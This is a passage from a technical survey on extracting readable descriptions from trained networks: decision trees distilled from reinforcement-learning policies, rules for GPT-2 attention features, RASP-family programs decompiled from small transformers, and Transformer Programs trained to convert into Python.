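Step 2 weights each state s by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a. The weight is the expected reward the network would lose by taking the worst action in s. It is near zero when the choice of action makes little difference.

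| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. The network played from images, but the tree used a few hand-chosen quantities, such as the position and velocity of the ball, so the tree does not describe how the network gets those quantities from the pixels.

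Bastani and colleagues report the tree's scores rather than its fidelity to the network, and they use a small artificial task to show how far the two measures can diverge. In that task, a policy that always moves left earns nothing, although it differs from the best policy in only one state along its route. Always moving right earns almost the maximum, even though that policy agrees with the best one only in its last state. A tree can therefore play as well as the network without choosing the same actions.

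Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted to verify the policy, and their verification also applies only to the tree. For simplified Pong, a solver found that the extracted tree could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. They corrected the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. They had no such proof for the network.

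Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) measure fidelity in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. Their tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, did so in only 63.3%, despite having 190,628 nodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds think random variation in the training labels may explain the gap, because they sampled actions from the network's probabilities instead of always taking its first choice.

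Size remains a problem for extracted trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reader can trace the tests behind any action of a deep VIPER tree but can't work through the whole computation unaided. Some of these trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER does not find the best tradeoff between size and performance. But harder tasks still seem to need large trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 50 input features had about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

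Limiting a tree's size can reduce its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) capped its trees at a size of 1,024. They matched the network on the simple task of driving a car up a hill, but on half-cheetah they scored 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader claim that VIPER is limited to problems with few input dimensions. That paper proposes a competing method, but the half-cheetah results are consistent with its claim.

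### Rules for attention features

TREPAN and VIPER use only a network's outputs or its estimates of reward. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead derives rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The rules describe single features rather than the whole model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

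For each output feature of an attention head, the method calculates two kinds of score from the weights. The value score of an input feature k measures how strongly k promotes the output feature when the head attends to k. The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. If both scores are high, the method produces a skip-gram rule, "k … q → output", which applies when k occurs somewhere before q. One example is "If … then".

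The dictionary has 24,576 input features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. The method keeps the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs by their scores or by their estimated effect on the output feature. The final description predicts that the output feature is active if any selected rule matches.

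Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from every attention head. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, but that features in later layers need more rules and are predicted less well. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts, which seldom resemble them. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes it hard to detect rules that match too often.

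Skip-gram rules cannot express exceptions. One feature is active on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but much less so if "twitter" also occurs. The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so the word hardly suppresses the feature directly. Instead, it draws attention away from "://". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. By their more cautious figure, over a quarter of first-layer features have one. As a decision list, the example would be:

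```
if "twitter" occurs earlier                          → inactive
if the token is "com" and "://" occurs earlier       → active
otherwise                                            → inactive
```

This list is approximate because attention has no strict order of priority. When Friedman and colleagues inserted distracting words into texts, activation fell further with each additional copy. They also found a few counting rules, including a feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. They left absence and counting out of the prediction test, so it is unclear how much these rules would improve the descriptions.

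### Reading a late rule

The main attraction of a decision list is that a single rule gives each answer, but that rule may be misleading when read alone. Rule 5 in the list for names gives the answer 1 for any word that reaches it. Without the rules before it, rule 5 would label "arrives" as a name.

This is less of a problem when the answers do not alternate. In the Florida list, every rule except the default gives the answer yes, so each rule is true by itself and the order makes no difference. The list was also stable, since CORELS found nearly the same rules on ten different training samples with λ = 0.005. Smaller values of λ gave longer lists that varied more between samples, which makes it harder to treat any particular rule as a finding.

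### The choice of conditions

The analyst decides which conditions a list may contain, and this can matter more than the choice of a list over a tree. With tests on single positions, majority on ten bits takes 210 rules and a default. If the language also has conditions of the form "the count of 1s exceeds k", one rule and a default are enough:

```
if the count of 1s exceeds 5   → 1
otherwise                      → 0
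```

This addition hardly affects the search. Rivest notes that his algorithm works with any family of conditions that is not too large and is quick to evaluate. For 50 bits, the count conditions add 50 candidates to the 5,001 conditions with at most two tests.

Parity on ten bits also shrinks, from 512 rules to ten and a default. The first rule answers 0 if the count exceeds 9, the next answers 1 if it exceeds 8, and so on down to "exceeds 0". The list still needs another rule for every extra bit, and the threshold in the majority rule also depends on the input length. A single majority rule for all lengths needs a condition that compares two counts, "more 1s than 0s".

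A decision list has no memory or loop, but a condition can supply some memory. Suppose an analyst runs a list once for each bit and allows it to test its own previous answer, which starts at 0. Two rules and a default then compute running parity:

```
if the bit is 1 and the previous answer was 0   → 1
if the bit is 0 and the previous answer was 1   → 1
otherwise                                       → 0
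```

These rules are the two-state automaton in another notation, so the analyst has in effect changed the target language.

A list of three rejecting rules and a default would handle bracket strings of any length if the conditions could be "some closing bracket has no partner", "the depth exceeds four somewhere" and "some opening bracket is never closed". But nearly all the computation would then happen inside the conditions, and the list would not show how the network tracks depth.

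Conditions based on a network's internal values also leave part of its computation unexplained. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. Its linear rules combine weighted variables from the model's internal layers, so they are not decision lists. With 16 variables from a single layer, the rules reached 83% to 89% fidelity on new texts in three tasks. On a text-message task, one variable was enough for 90% fidelity on the data used to build the rule. A rule with one variable is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers compute that variable.

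## Extracting a RASP program from an ordinary transformer

A decision list can't describe how a transformer combines information from different positions, so this part of the computation stays inside the list's conditions. RASP has operations for combining that information. Its programs transform whole sequences at once, as transformers do, and each operation corresponds roughly to an attention head or an MLP.

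### Two small RASP programs

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), every RASP program starts with two sequences: `tokens`, the input symbols, and `indices`, their positions counted from 0. It builds new sequences from these with the following operations.

- A per-position operation applies the same function at every position. On "hey", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3.
- `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false. Each row belongs to one position, the query, and marks the positions that it selects, the keys.
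- `aggregate` uses the table to average a sequence. If a row selects the first two positions of 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 15. If a row selects only one position, `aggregate` copies the value there, which also works for symbols.

A histogram program counts how often each symbol occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

On "hello", the rows for h, e and o each mark one position, and the rows for the two l's each mark both l's. The operation `selector_width` counts the marks in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

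Attention takes averages, so it can't count directly, but a program can recover a count from an average. For example, Weiss and colleagues compute the input's length, n, by averaging a sequence with 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. The average over all positions is 1/n, and a per-position operation turns that into n.

In GPT-type models, a row can mark only its own position and earlier ones. The histogram of "hello" then becomes 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, because the row for the first l cannot mark the second. The value at the last position is the predicted next symbol. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but generating one symbol at a time acts as an outer loop.

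The copy program takes as input a start marker, a string with no repeated symbols, and a separator. It must output the same string, followed by an end marker.

```
before = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match  = select(before, tokens, ==)
next   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The sequence `before` holds the symbol just before each position. `match` selects the positions that come right after an earlier copy of the current symbol, and `next` fetches the symbol there. The steps for the string "dog" are as follows.

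| Current symbol | Symbol that followed it earlier | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | None; a special rule fetches the symbol after the start marker | d |
| d | o | o |
| o | g | g |
| g | Separator | End marker, by a second special rule |

The program fails on "dodge" because both o and g follow a d, and `aggregate` mixes them. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that perform this lookup, and they call them induction heads.

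A RASP program can also be turned into a network. The compiler by Weiss and colleagues works out how many layers and heads a program needs, and *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that produces the weights. Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer on a harder histogram task, using both the correct answers and the attention patterns of a RASP program for the task. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like the program's. This leaves open whether ordinary training, on answers alone, would produce anything like a RASP program.

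### What the dialects change

Original RASP allows programs that transformers can't easily learn, and its equal attention weights don't match the attention in trained networks well. Each dialect changes the language for a different purpose.

| Dialect | Values | How a position uses other positions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASP-L | Symbols and numbers, without free arithmetic on positions | Selects and aggregates itself and earlier positions | Predicting what transformers learn |
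| B-RASP | True or false | Copies a value from one position | Proofs about heads that attend to a single position |
| C-RASP | Counts, and true or false | Counts the positions that meet a condition | Proofs about which tasks carry over to longer inputs |
| D-RASP | Lists of real numbers | Takes a weighted average with softmax weights | Translating trained transformers |

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) introduced RASP-L as a learnable subset of RASP. According to *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), RASP-L excludes direct operations on positions because programs that use them may not generalise to longer inputs. For example, a program might fetch the symbol at half the current position. A network that learns a separate embedding for each position would have to learn separately that 70 is half of 140, and short training strings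 contain no examples of this.

RASP programs can still simulate most Turing machines without position arithmetic. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* constructs such programs for inputs in which no sequence of n symbols occurs twice, and the number of lines in a program grows in proportion to n. However, RASP-L rules out computing parity by counting and taking the remainder, and *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) notes that RASP-L has no short program for the full parity function.

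D-RASP uses softmax weights because trained attention heads do. A trained head may spread its attention over every earlier position, which B-RASP cannot represent, and may weight some positions more than others, which C-RASP does not allow.

### The conjecture about short programs

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a GPT-type transformer, trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution, is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

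1. One transformer, with fixed weights, can compute the function for inputs of every length.
2. The function has a simple program in RASP-L.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

To see why the third condition matters, suppose that every training string for the majority task began with its more common symbol. The rule "output the first symbol" would then fit all the training data, and the network might learn that rule instead of majority.

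The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy model. They claim only that RASP-L predicts which tasks transformers will generalise on, not that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

In one of their tasks, counting, the model is given 2 and 5 and writes 2, 3, 4, 5. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. Transformers also generalised well to inputs ten symbols longer than any in training on the other tasks that had a short RASP-L program, but not on those without one, which included parity and addition. Zhou and colleagues then changed the input format and had the model write down intermediate results, so that short RASP-L programs existed for both tasks. Transformers trained from scratch on the new versions generalised,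 which the researchers describe as a first for these two tasks. I think this is better evidence for the conjecture than the original sorting of tasks, because it tested a prediction about the effect of a change.

 

The sorting is weak because the "hard" tasks were those for which Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program, which doesn't prove that none exists. The later C-RASP results of Huang, Yang and colleagues largely fix this by proving which languages have no program. Altabaa and colleagues could not get bounded brackets to carry over to length 256, which still counts against the conjecture. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* adds a theoretical reason for doubt. A large transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations together, so a task with a short program may not be easy to learn.

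### Translating the network exactly

Extraction can test the conjecture more directly, by checking whether networks that generalise contain short programs. Huang and colleagues designed D-RASP for this. A D-RASP program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list of 0s with a single 1 that marks the symbol, and `pos` marks the position in the same way. A `select` operation scores how strongly position i attends to position s:

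score(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(s)

Here v_q and v_k are the query and key variables, and A is a matrix with a row for each entry of the query and a column for each entry of the key. If both variables are `token` and A has large numbers on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, each position attends to earlier copies of its own symbol. The `aggregate` operation adds up the scores from one or more selectors and turns them into weights:

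weight(i, s) = exp(score(i, s)) / Σ exp(score(i, s′)), summed over all s′ ≤ i

If all the scores are 0, the weights are equal, and averaging `token` gives the share of each symbol so far. If one score is far above the rest, the result is nearly a copy of the value at that position. Per-position operations represent MLPs, and a final operation, `project`, converts variables into scores for the next symbol.

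The main obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position before they enter an attention head or an MLP. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the effect of one contribution to the residual stream depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed scale γ′ can replace the varying one with almost no change to the network's outputs:

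(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β  ⇒  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They cite work by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to meet this assumption with little loss of performance.

Fixing the scale makes it possible to follow each contribution separately. The residual stream entering the first layer is E·`token` + P·`pos`, where E and P are the embedding matrices. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four parts: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each part becomes one `select` line. The matrix for the first part is EᵀQᵀKE, where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. It has one row and one column per symbol, regardless of the network's width, so a reader can see which symbols attend to which.

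The head then averages `token` and `pos` separately, which creates two new variables. The next layer receives these along with the original two and the MLP's output, and the process repeats. Each variable therefore follows one path through the network, such as "the symbols, averaged by the second head of layer 1 and then by the third head of layer 2". Huang and colleagues prove that if the fixed scales reproduce layer normalisation exactly, the program has the same outputs as the transformer. The residual stream at every layer is also a linear combination of the program's variables.

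The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The line counts below are for a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, with each MLP split into a separate operation for each input.

| Layer | Variables going in | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Per-position lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
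| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Another 20,000 `project` lines and two final lines bring the total to 16,201,616. Almost all of them are `select` lines, because every head needs one for each pair of variables. A one-layer model with four heads takes only 56 lines. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would take about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Pruning and naming the parts

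Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning the network in stages. They first remove connections between whole components, such as from one head's output to another head's query. Removing a connection eliminates every path through it. They then expand what is left into separate paths, prune those paths, and finally prune the individual query–key products.

Each connection has a gate. When the gate is closed, the receiving component gets a learned constant instead of a signal that depends on the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

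(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

The first term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first stage also learns the fixed scales for layer normalisation. A larger λ gives shorter programs that match the network less well, so Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with at least 90% match. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. An output counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every scored position, so one wrong symbol in a long copied string makes the whole string a mismatch.

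The next step replaces learned parts with primitives from a library. The library's matrices include "same symbol", "one position earlier" and "every third position", and its MLP operations include leaving the input unchanged, sharpening it and keeping only its largest entry. To test a candidate for an MLP, the method applies it to recorded inputs and finds the linear map that brings the results closest to the MLP's real outputs. It then substitutes the candidate into the network and measures the match again. If no candidate works, the analyst has to work out what the MLP does from sample inputs and outputs. Matrices without a matching primitive are trained further to push their entries towards zero and whole numbers.

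In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. A reader therefore still has to interpret most of the operations from tables of numbers or samples. The average match stayed at 95% when primitives were substituted into the pruned programs, but some programs matched less well afterwards. One program for three interleaved majority tasks fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. Both ended below the 90% threshold, although other models trained on the same tasks gave final programs above it.

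### Which networks gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Extraction used the whole range of lengths, so a program also had to reproduce the network's behaviour on strings longer than those in training. The table counts tasks by whether the best model generalised.

| Type of task | Generalised | Program extracted | Did not generalise | Program extracted |
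|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The most-frequent-symbol task shows how much pruning can remove. The 56-line program for a one-layer model and the 16,201,616-line program for a four-layer model both shrank to essentially the same three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
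```

Line 1 has no selector, so all positions get equal weight and `a1` holds the share of each symbol. Line 2 uses each symbol's share as its score and ignores the markers. For "abac", the share of a is twice that of b or c, so the program outputs a. The program extracted for majority is equivalent but compares only two symbols.

Parity was one of the three algorithmic tasks on which models did not generalise, along with binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The best parity model was right on 93.9% of strings within the training lengths but only 63.2% of the longest ones, and no program reached the threshold.

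For all five formal languages on which the network generalised but yielded no program, the method failed when the fixed scales replaced layer normalisation. One of the five is the memory-cell language, which C-RASP cannot express, so Huang and colleagues regard that failure as consistent with the theory. They note that their test strings may have been too easy to expose the network's errors. The limits of C-RASP do not explain the failure on brackets nested at most three deep, since the method worked for depths two, four and twelve.

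Some models that do not generalise to longer inputs can still be decompiled, although *Decompiling Transformers*, a web page about the method by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, says they cannot. The same researchers trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. For interleaved majority, they extracted programs from two models although none of the ten generalised. For reverse copying, they extracted nine programs but only eight models generalised. Some models also generalised but gave no program: all ten did so when copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, but only seven gave programs.

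The same tests also support the extracted programs. For the most frequent symbol, all ten models gave the same program, even though the pruned networks had seven different sets of connections. A program does not record which head or layer performs an operation, so networks that are wired differently can have the same program.

### The copy program

For copying strings without repeated symbols, the extracted program is the induction-head program from the "dog" example. In slightly simplified notation:

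```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = fixed preference for the end marker
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous symbol at each position. Lines 3 and 4 find the position whose stored symbol matches the current one and copy the symbol at that position, with a special case for the separator. Line 5 outputs the copied symbol, and the preference in line 6 determines the output when there is nothing left to copy. Every operation matched a primitive, and the program agreed with the network on 94% of strings. Zhou and colleagues had proposed this mechanism for the task before anyone could extract it from a trained model.

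When symbols may repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols may not, the lookup needs more than one symbol. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from the same training run. The earlier one, from step 3,300, has one selector that matches the current symbol and another that matches the symbol before it. Adding their scores gives the highest score to the position that matches both. In the program from the final model, an MLP combines three neighbouring symbols into one variable with an entry for each of the more than 4,000 possible triples, and attention compares the triples. The earlier program is simpler and matches its network better, at 99% compared with 91%. Merrill and Tsilivis found that further training made automata easier to extract, but here it made the program more complicated.

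### The program for brackets at most four deep

In the bracket task, the network reads a valid string and outputs, after every symbol, the set of symbols that may come next. With its variables renamed, the extracted program has these four lines:

```
1. shares     = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. allowed    = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores     = project(inp=allowed, op=(inp==out))
4. next_set   = sigmoid(scores)
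```

Line 1 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the amount one symbol contributes to the average. Line 2 subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets. It allows an opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket if the difference is positive, and the end marker if it is zero. The sigmoid in line 4 then gives a separate yes or no for each symbol.

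| String so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Opening bracket or end |
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | Either bracket |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Closing bracket |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Opening bracket or end |

The program matched the network on 99% of strings. Line 2 is still the network's own MLP because no primitive fitted it. The rule about the lead comes from inspecting sample inputs and outputs, and it depends on smaller differences as the string grows. After 150 brackets, one more open bracket changes the lead by only 1/151.

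The program is shorter than the C-RASP program for the same brackets because it does not count earlier violations. The invalid string `())(` produces the same shares as `(())`, so the program allows both to end. The training and test strings were all valid, so we cannot tell from the 99% match whether the network makes the same mistake. An analyst could still use the program to check a string by confirming that it allowed each symbol just before that symbol appeared. This check would reject `())(` at the third bracket.

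The programs for depths two and twelve are longer. Their attention gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and later operations have to compensate.

In another program, attention replaces the states of an automaton. Strings in the seventh Tomita language, on which the k-means automata failed, have four blocks, in this version 0s, 1s, 0s and 1s. The first attention operation collects the 1s that came before each 0. At each 1, the second operation checks whether any earlier 0 collected a 1. If one did, the string has already gone from 1s to 0s and back to 1s, so the program forbids another 0. The program matched the network on 98% of strings.

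### When D-RASP and C-RASP coincide

The bracket program uses no positions, and its attention amounts to counting. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs of a certain kind compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The theorem has three conditions:

- The program does not use `pos`.
- Every number in the `select` and `project` operations is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction or whole number.
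- The program rounds the results of aggregation and per-position operations down to a fixed number of bits.

The logarithms matter because softmax applies the exponential function to each score. If opening brackets have a score of log 2 and all other symbols have a score of 0, each opening bracket gets exactly twice the weight of any other symbol. Every average is then a ratio of weighted counts. After rounding, the average has only finitely many possible values, and a C-RASP program can determine which by comparing sums of counts.

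In the other direction, D-RASP can reproduce a C-RASP comparison, which checks whether a weighted sum of counts is at least zero. It computes each position's contribution to the sum and averages the contributions with equal weights. Dividing by the length doesn't change the sign, and rounding down keeps a negative average negative.

The proof that C-RASP cannot express parity therefore applies to these D-RASP programs too, but not to D-RASP in general. For even-length strings of a's, the extracted program fetches the position of the start marker, and an MLP checks whether its distance from the current position is even. C-RASP cannot do this without positional tests.

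### How far the method reaches

The models in these experiments had one, two or four layers and were at most 256 numbers wide. They used absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own learned list of numbers. Most current language models encode positions in other ways, but Huang and colleagues chose absolute embeddings because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them.

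Each model learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short RASP program could describe an entire language model, because its training data are so varied. A language model may still contain small programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are one reason to think so. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on a language model.

They tested whether extraction failed because the program had to match the network on long strings. They used six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but generalised poorly. Five got every string of 101 to 150 symbols wrong. When the program had to match only on strings of up to 50 symbols, three of the six passed. For the other three, fixing the scales of layer normalisation still reduced the match to nearly zero, so even their correct answers on short strings depended on a computation that the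 method could not simplify. The programs from the three that passed don't explain why those models fail on longer strings, because the programs' outputs no longer match the networks' at those lengths.

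## Training a transformer that converts into a program

A finished network may not fit the target language, as happened in several of Huang and colleagues' extractions. An analyst who can train a new network can choose the language first, then build a transformer that can only implement programs in that language.

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer so that every final setting of its weights corresponds to a program in a language modelled on RASP. They called the result a Transformer Program. They found the weights by training and then converted them into Python, whereas the compiler in *Tracr* starts from a hand-written program.

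### One attention head as a set of choices

A Transformer Program keeps each variable in its own slot of the residual stream. The stream starts with two variables, the symbol and its position. Every component puts its output in a new slot, so no component can change what another has stored. In the basic version, each variable takes one of k values, which the network stores as a one-hot list, with a 1 for the current value and 0s for the others.

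An attention head works in four steps:

1. Three gates choose which variables serve as query, key and value. Each gate is a one-hot list with one entry per variable.
2. A predicate table assigns one matching key value to each possible query value.
3. Each position attends to exactly one position, the nearest one with a matching key, or to the start marker if there is no match. This is hard attention.
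4. The head copies the value variable from that position into its own slot.

In one small task, the input alternates between letters and digits and ends with a letter. The network must output the digit that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for `a1b2b2a` is 1. A network with two layers and one head per layer learned the following choices and made no errors on the test set.

| Head | Query | Key | Value | Predicate table |
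|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Position | Position | Symbol | Each position matches the one before it |
| Second layer | Symbol | First head's output | Symbol | Each letter matches itself |

The two heads perform the induction-head lookup from the copy program. The first head stores the previous symbol at each position. At the final `a`, the second head selects the position whose stored symbol is `a` and copies the 1 from there.

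The learned table differs slightly from this summary because its row for position 9 points to position 0 instead of position 8. The error is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter, and the second head only needs the symbols that come before digits. But the table does not mark which rows matter, so a reader has to work that out.

Even one head choosing between two variables of eight values each has 134,217,728 possible settings, because its three gates can be set in 2³ = 8 ways and its predicate table in 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways. A head in the next layer can also choose a third variable, which raises its count to about 453 million. Together the two heads have about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 1,900 years to try them all.

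Limiting each query value to one key value keeps these numbers down. If a query value could match any set of key values, a single head would have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible tables. Friedman and colleagues tried this looser rule in preliminary experiments and got similar accuracy but programs that were harder to understand. But the stricter rule makes "less than" difficult to express, and several hand-written RASP programs use that comparison for sorting.

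The full language has three more components. A numerical head adds up a number from every matching position, so it can count. A per-position layer is a lookup table that reads two variables and returns a category. Finally, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables, and picks the answer with the highest score. The classifier's weights are ordinary learned numbers, so this step is less readable than the rest.

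All three example functions can be written in this language for inputs up to a fixed length. For majority, one head counts the 1s, another counts the 0s, and the classifier compares them. For parity, a lookup table labels each possible count of 1s as odd or even. For brackets, two heads count the opening and closing brackets so far, a table marks the pairs of counts that break a rule, and a later head searches for a mark. But the lookup tables need an entry for every possible count, and a predicate table over positions needs a row for every position, so a program with such tables has no rule for longer inputs.

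### Gumbel relaxation

Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing gate, so the Gumbel relaxation replaces each choice with a weighted mixture during training. Every option i has a learned score z_i. At each training step, the procedure draws a random number g_i for each option from the Gumbel distribution and computes

weight_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ exp((z_j + g_j)/τ), summed over all options j

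The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the option with the higher score. Ignoring the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 58% and 42% at τ = 3. At τ = 0.01, the first option gets almost all the weight. The noise makes training also try the other option. Even at very low temperatures, the option with the lower score is chosen in about 27% of draws.

Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, then kept the most likely option for every gate and table row. For the head with 134,217,728 combinations, training adjusts only 70 scores, six for the gates and 64 for the table.

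The conversion to Python is mechanical. Each head becomes a function with one branch per query value, and the conversion merges branches that return the same key. In a lookup table, the most common output becomes the default. These and similar simplifications shortened the best program for one kind of bracket from 9,975 lines to 892. The Python program computes the same function as the network with its final choices, and a programmer can step through it with a debugger.

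### What the first programs did

Friedman and colleagues trained networks on seven small tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of up to 8 or 16 symbols. On five tasks, the best program got more than 99% of the output symbols right. The lowest accuracy was 75.69%, on listing the distinct symbols from most to least frequent.

The programs often worked differently from those a person would write. A sorting program with over 99% accuracy had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier weights, and combined many heuristics to produce its output. For example, one head searches for a 1 when the program fills the first two places and for a 4 when it fills places three to six. If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score of 1 for the early places. The hand-written RASP program for sorting needs only two layers and one head.

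Accuracy per symbol can make such programs look better than they are. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 models on these tasks and two versions of addition, and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table shows their best models for the seven original tasks.

| Task | Symbols right, Friedman and colleagues | Symbols right, Lee and colleagues | Complete answers right, Lee and colleagues |
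|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100.0% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Brackets of one kind | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets of two kinds | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count the symbols with the same frequency (double histogram) | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Order symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |

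Even the two programs with perfect scores made errors. Lee and colleagues translated the programs into logical constraints and used a solver to search for wrong answers. The sorting program turned 333333 into 133333. The histogram program returned 6 for every symbol in a string of seven 4s. Its counting head correctly counted seven, but no training example had required that answer, so the classifier had no label for it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

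An analyst can search for errors in this way because the network's components are discrete, but the search time rises quickly with input length. For one double-histogram program, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of six symbols and a start marker, and did not finish within eight hours for inputs one symbol longer. Lee and colleagues checked the longer inputs by running the program on all 279,936 of them.

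The program for ordering by frequency had 2,145 lines and 96 attention and lookup components. Its individual errors could be explained, but the whole program could not. On the input 1343444, for example, it gave 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. For the second place, the contributions from all but one head gave 3 a score of 15.894 and 4 a score of 15.797. The remaining head correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier used this count to subtract 8.584 from the score of 3 and only 1.445 from the score of 4, so 4 won. A reader can therefore understand every line of such a program without knowing why the weights have the values they do.

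### Is the language or the training at fault?

When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for standard transformers and fell further for Transformer Programs. The gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case. They argue that the main cause is optimisation, because for many of the tasks they can write a perfect program in the language, but training does not find it.

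Friedman and colleagues tested this on reversing a string. In the known solution, the first head copies the position of the end marker, a lookup table subtracts the current position, and the second head fetches the symbol at the resulting position. They set some of these parts by hand before training and initialized the others randomly. The contents of the lookup table and the classifier weights always had to be learned.

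| Additional parts left random | Symbols right in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Choice of inputs for the lookup table | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| First head's predicate table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| First head's gates | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Second head's predicate table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
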